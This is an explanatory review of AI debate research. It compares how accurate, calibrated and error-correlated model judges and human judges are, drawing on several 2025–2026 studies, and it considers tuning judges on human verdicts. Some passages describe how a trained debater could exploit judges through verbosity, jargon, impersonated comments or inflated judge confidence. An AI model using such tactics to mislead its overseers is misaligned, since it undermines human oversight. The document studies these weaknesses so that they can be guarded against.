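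Developers could therefore gain more by adding a few people to a panel of models than by adding more models, provided that people's errors are less correlated with the models' errors than the models' errors are with each other. This is probably true of errors caused by impersonated comments and declarations of victory. But the detective debates suggest some overlap in the errors caused by verbosity and jargon, so a debater that had learned to rely on those could also win over the people on the panel.

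## How closely do model judges match people on the same debates?

The evidence so far suggests that model judges match people only loosely. In debates about COVID-19, people and a model judge were almost equally accurate, but they reached the same verdict only about two thirds of the time. In another test, strong models ranked debate speeches much as people did, but the speeches differed widely in quality, which makes ranking easier.

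The debaters in the two newest comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, were ordinary models told to win. Nobody had trained them against a judge or selected their arguments for persuasiveness. The results therefore show how closely model and human judges match before a debater has learned to exploit either one, and the match could get worse after that.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true. They could cite web pages that the judge couldn't open, and the researchers included unreliable pages so that the false side had something to cite. The human judges came from a group of 68 people, half with mainstream views of the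 pandemic and half who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. (The researchers also tested debates about climate claims, but only with model judges.)

The model judge was GPT-4o. The default version got ordinary instructions, and the other version got a persona describing one of the human participants, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate | Same verdict as the human judge |
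|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 78.5% | 66.1% |

The first two accuracies are very close, but the default judge and people often made mistakes on different debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree in 58% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The observed agreement is 67.9%, only about 10 points higher. This implies that the person and the model were both wrong in about 14% of debates. People were wrong in 30%, so the model shared a little under half of their mistakes. The correlation between the two sets of errors is about 0.24.

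The same calculation for the judge with a persona gives about 0.12. The drop could be chance, since each agreement rate comes from 448 debates and has a standard error of about 2 points. Still, there is no sign that describing a person to the model led it to make the same errors as that person, and the description made it more accurate than the people it was supposed to imitate.

These correlations probably understate how alike the judges are. Judges could ask questions between rounds, and Rahman and colleagues reran each claim for the model, so a person and a model assessing the same claim probably read different debates. Two people would also disagree some of the time, and without knowing how often, it is hard to say whether 68% agreement is poor or close to the best any judge could manage.

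In consultancy, the default judge agreed with people only 52% of the time. If the consultants argued for the same answers in both runs, the model can't have believed every consultant, as some earlier model judges nearly did. People sided with the consultant in about 73% of sessions, so a model that always did so would have agreed with them 73% of the time. Personas raised agreement to 65%.

The consultancy sessions also show that people can be credulous. They sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. People in the story experiments resisted wrong consultants much better, perhaps because those judges were trained and had verified quotations.

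### Judges who start in different places

Carro and colleagues asked human and model judges to choose between two statements before and after reading a debate about little-known science or technology, such as supersonic airliners or mirror-image molecules. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

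People and models had different starting points partly because the researchers picked obscure subjects and balanced the sample so that about half the people held a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The wrong statement in each pair followed from that belief. The models had probably read about these subjects in training, so most of their initial answers were right and the debates had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it.

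A fairer comparison is how often each judge corrected a wrong first answer and how often it abandoned a right one, both of which are in the published reversal rates. The table also combines the main group of people with two other groups who read the same kind of debate before discussing it.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
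| People, main group (92) | 41% | 58% | 35% | 11% |
| People, all three groups (324) | 48% | 59% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 43% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 30% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 43% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers no more often than people did. A judge that started at 85.3% accuracy, as Claude did, but changed its answers at the rates of the 324 people would end at about 77%, slightly below Claude's actual result. A judge that started at 48% and changed its answers at Claude's rates would improve to about 53%. Much of the contrast between people who learn from debate and a model that doesn't may therefore come from their different starting accuracies.

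This calculation is rough because each model began with only 14 to 30 wrong answers, and a wrong answer from a model with broad knowledge may be harder to correct than a person's wrong guess. Still, it suggests that GPT-5.2 was a better judge than people, since it corrected wrong answers at least as often as they did and almost never abandoned a right one.

The main group's gain of 16 points is also probably too high. That group happened to start lower than the others, and the gain across all 324 people was 10 points.

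Carro and colleagues tried to even out the starting points by instructing each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. That brought the models' initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for the other three. The differences were larger among judges who started with the false belief. People's accuracy rose from 20% to 44% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%.

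But a model told to believe something is different from a person who believes it. The prompt asked the model to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. GPT-5.2 may have kept the false belief because it was following the first instruction.

Hiding the source text is a cleaner way to limit a model's information. Khan and colleagues did that in their story experiments, and debate helped both the model judge and the human judges.

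The smaller open models differed from people in a cruder way, by favoring the side they read first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when it read the correct side first and 42% when it read that side second. A developer can average the verdicts from both orders, but half of them would still be less accurate than chance.

### Juries of people and juries of models

In the same experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and counted their votes afterwards. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting votes by confidence raised that to 65.3%. Individuals in the three groups were right 59% of the time. If their errors were independent, majorities of three would be right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. However, 72 juries are too few to rule out a fair amount of shared error.

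Juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 53.8% accuracy with majority voting and 55.3% with weighted voting, and neither was a significant improvement on the jury's vote before the debate. The researchers had given two of the three copies the same belief, which was true in half the juries and false in the other half, and this made a result near 50% likely. Model juries were right 95% of the time when the majority started with the true belief and 12% when it started with the false one. People's votes depended much less on their starting beliefs, and the corresponding figures for their juries were 83% and 42%.

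Using seven copies instead of three made no significant difference. Making three copies discuss the case until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in juries of seven that mixed models from several companies. These models also had demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

People gained nothing from discussion. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

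In another condition, one person discussed each debate with two models that argued for opposite answers. The person's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance. The researchers measured how the discussion affected the person, so this doesn't test whether adding people's votes to a panel of models would make the panel harder to exploit. The results from Rahman and colleagues are more encouraging on that point, because if the errors of a person and a model have a correlation of only about 0.24, each could correct many of the other's mistakes.

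### Confidence on the same transcripts

Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and people were somewhat underconfident on the same transcripts. People's confidence was still a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. In debates with finished transcripts, people gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and those verdicts were 94% accurate. The model's confidence was much less useful in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts weren't very accurate.

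Two features of the setup may have widened the gap. People, unlike the model, could not state a confidence above 95%, so anyone who was nearly always right had to look underconfident. More importantly, GPT-4-Turbo had already selected each of these arguments as the best of 16 drafts, and the researchers measured its confidence with the same prompt they had used for the selection. The draft with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. This error always favours the consultant in consultancy, but it partly cancels in debate because it affects both sides.

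Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from optimising against this judge, rather than from a general trait of model judges. If so, this is a small example of failed transfer, because the selection inflated the model's confidence without making people overconfident. Measuring the judge's confidence on unselected arguments would show how much of the overconfidence was there from the start.

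Overconfidence alone is easy to correct. If a judge's probabilities are too extreme but in the right order, a developer can shrink the log odds. Halving them turns 98% into 87.5% and leaves 50% unchanged. This doesn't help when a judge is most confident about the wrong cases, as GPT-4-Turbo sometimes was in consultancy. A debater trained on that confidence would learn to make the arguments that raise it most, and rescaling wouldn't change which arguments those are.

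The people who judged the COVID-19 claims, by contrast, were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they put their confidence above 80%. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so they did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. A model judge whose confidence matched that of the trained readers of story debates would not match these people.

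### Do models and people rate speeches alike?

Training a debater requires judging which of its arguments is stronger, so agreement on how good an argument is may matter more than agreement on who won. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people on 631 opening speeches about public policy. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems from 2021 or earlier produced the rest.

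The best models agreed with an individual rater about as well as another rater did. Five strong model judges' average scores for the eight sources of speeches also correlated with people's at 0.85 to 0.92, though none ranked the sources exactly as people did. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest.

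These correlations are high partly because the speeches varied so much. They ranged from text written by GPT-2, a 2019 model that often lost its thread, to speeches by expert debaters. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of a quality that all judges recognise, with standard deviation q, and a personal taste, with standard deviation t. The correlation between two judges is then:

r = q² / (q² + t²)

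If quality varies three times as much as taste, r is 0.9. Drafts by one model for the same side of the same question vary much less in quality. If their quality varies only as much as taste, r falls to 0.5, even with the same judges. Best-of-N and debate training both depend on comparing drafts like these, but Sternlicht and colleagues didn't test such comparisons.

Comparisons between debaters call for similar caution. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study that found larger and more capable Claude models were more persuasive. Model judges and people could agree that a newer model argues better than an older one simply because it is better in most respects, but they might still disagree about which of the newer model's arguments to reward.

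The models also exaggerated differences. Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, nearly two points lower than people did. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 people's ratings might account for some of the difference by smoothing out extremes. Averaging would narrow the spread of scores for single speeches, but it wouldn't raise a group's mean, so it can't explain this gap. A developer who measures a debater's progress by a model's scores may therefore overestimate how much people's ratings will improve.

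The five strong judges all rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the new speeches, and they note that the higher scores may have been due to style. GPT-4.1 wrote neat paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, whereas the experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking.

People were less impressed by Llama 3.1 405B, which debated in a different format. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 100 debates between Llama and 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. Llama won 51.2% of them. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness and evidence. If model judges give more weight to presentation than people do, that would explain both this result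 and the GPT-4.1 result. Llama could also be a weaker debater than GPT-4.1. Having people rate the GPT-4.1 speeches would help to separate these explanations.

### Teaching a judge to imitate people

The obvious remedy for a poor match is to tune the model judge on human verdicts. If a share h of people side with answer A after reading a debate, and the judge gives A probability p, training lowers this loss:

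−[h × log p + (1 − h) × log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p = h. If 70% of people would believe the wrong answer in a debate, a judge that imitated them perfectly would give that answer a probability of 70%, while a perfect judge tuned on correct answers would give it 0%. The debater defending the wrong answer would earn a large reward from the first judge and none from the second.

A model judge can predict people's judgments well without keeping debaters honest. If it imitated people perfectly, every gain in persuasiveness would carry over to people, including gains made by misleading them, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

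Most attempts to improve model judges have aimed at accuracy. Khan and colleagues made GPT-4-Turbo 6 points more accurate by putting a few example debates, labelled with the correct answers, in its prompt. They expected debates that human judges had got wrong to work better as examples, but up to four of them worked no better than ordinary ones. Even if they had raised accuracy more, they would have taught the model where to disagree with human judges.

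Two results give some evidence that a model can be trained to imitate human judges. Arnesen and colleagues tuned a judge, and Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select political arguments. Neither result shows how often a tuned judge and a person, given two arguments for the same side of a debate, would prefer the same one.

Personas are an easier substitute because they require a description of the person but no verdicts. In the COVID-19 study, they made the model match people more closely in consultancy but not in debate. The persona judge was also given the participants' beliefs about the pandemic, which most developers wouldn't have.

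Google DeepMind's safety team said in 2024 that it was training model judges to be better proxies for human judges and planned to train debaters afterwards. It does not seem to have published results from the work on judges. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters at Google in 2026, but they used an untuned model as the judge. Sternlicht and colleagues also tested only prompted judges and left tuned ones to future work.

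More useful data now exist for tuning a judge on human verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues had only about 160 human mistakes to tune their judge on. People made about 134 mistakes in the debates about COVID-19 and another 134 in the three groups that read debates about technology. Both teams have released their data. However, a judge tuned on these verdicts would have learned how people react to prompted debaters, and it might predict people's verdicts less well once a debater had trained against it.
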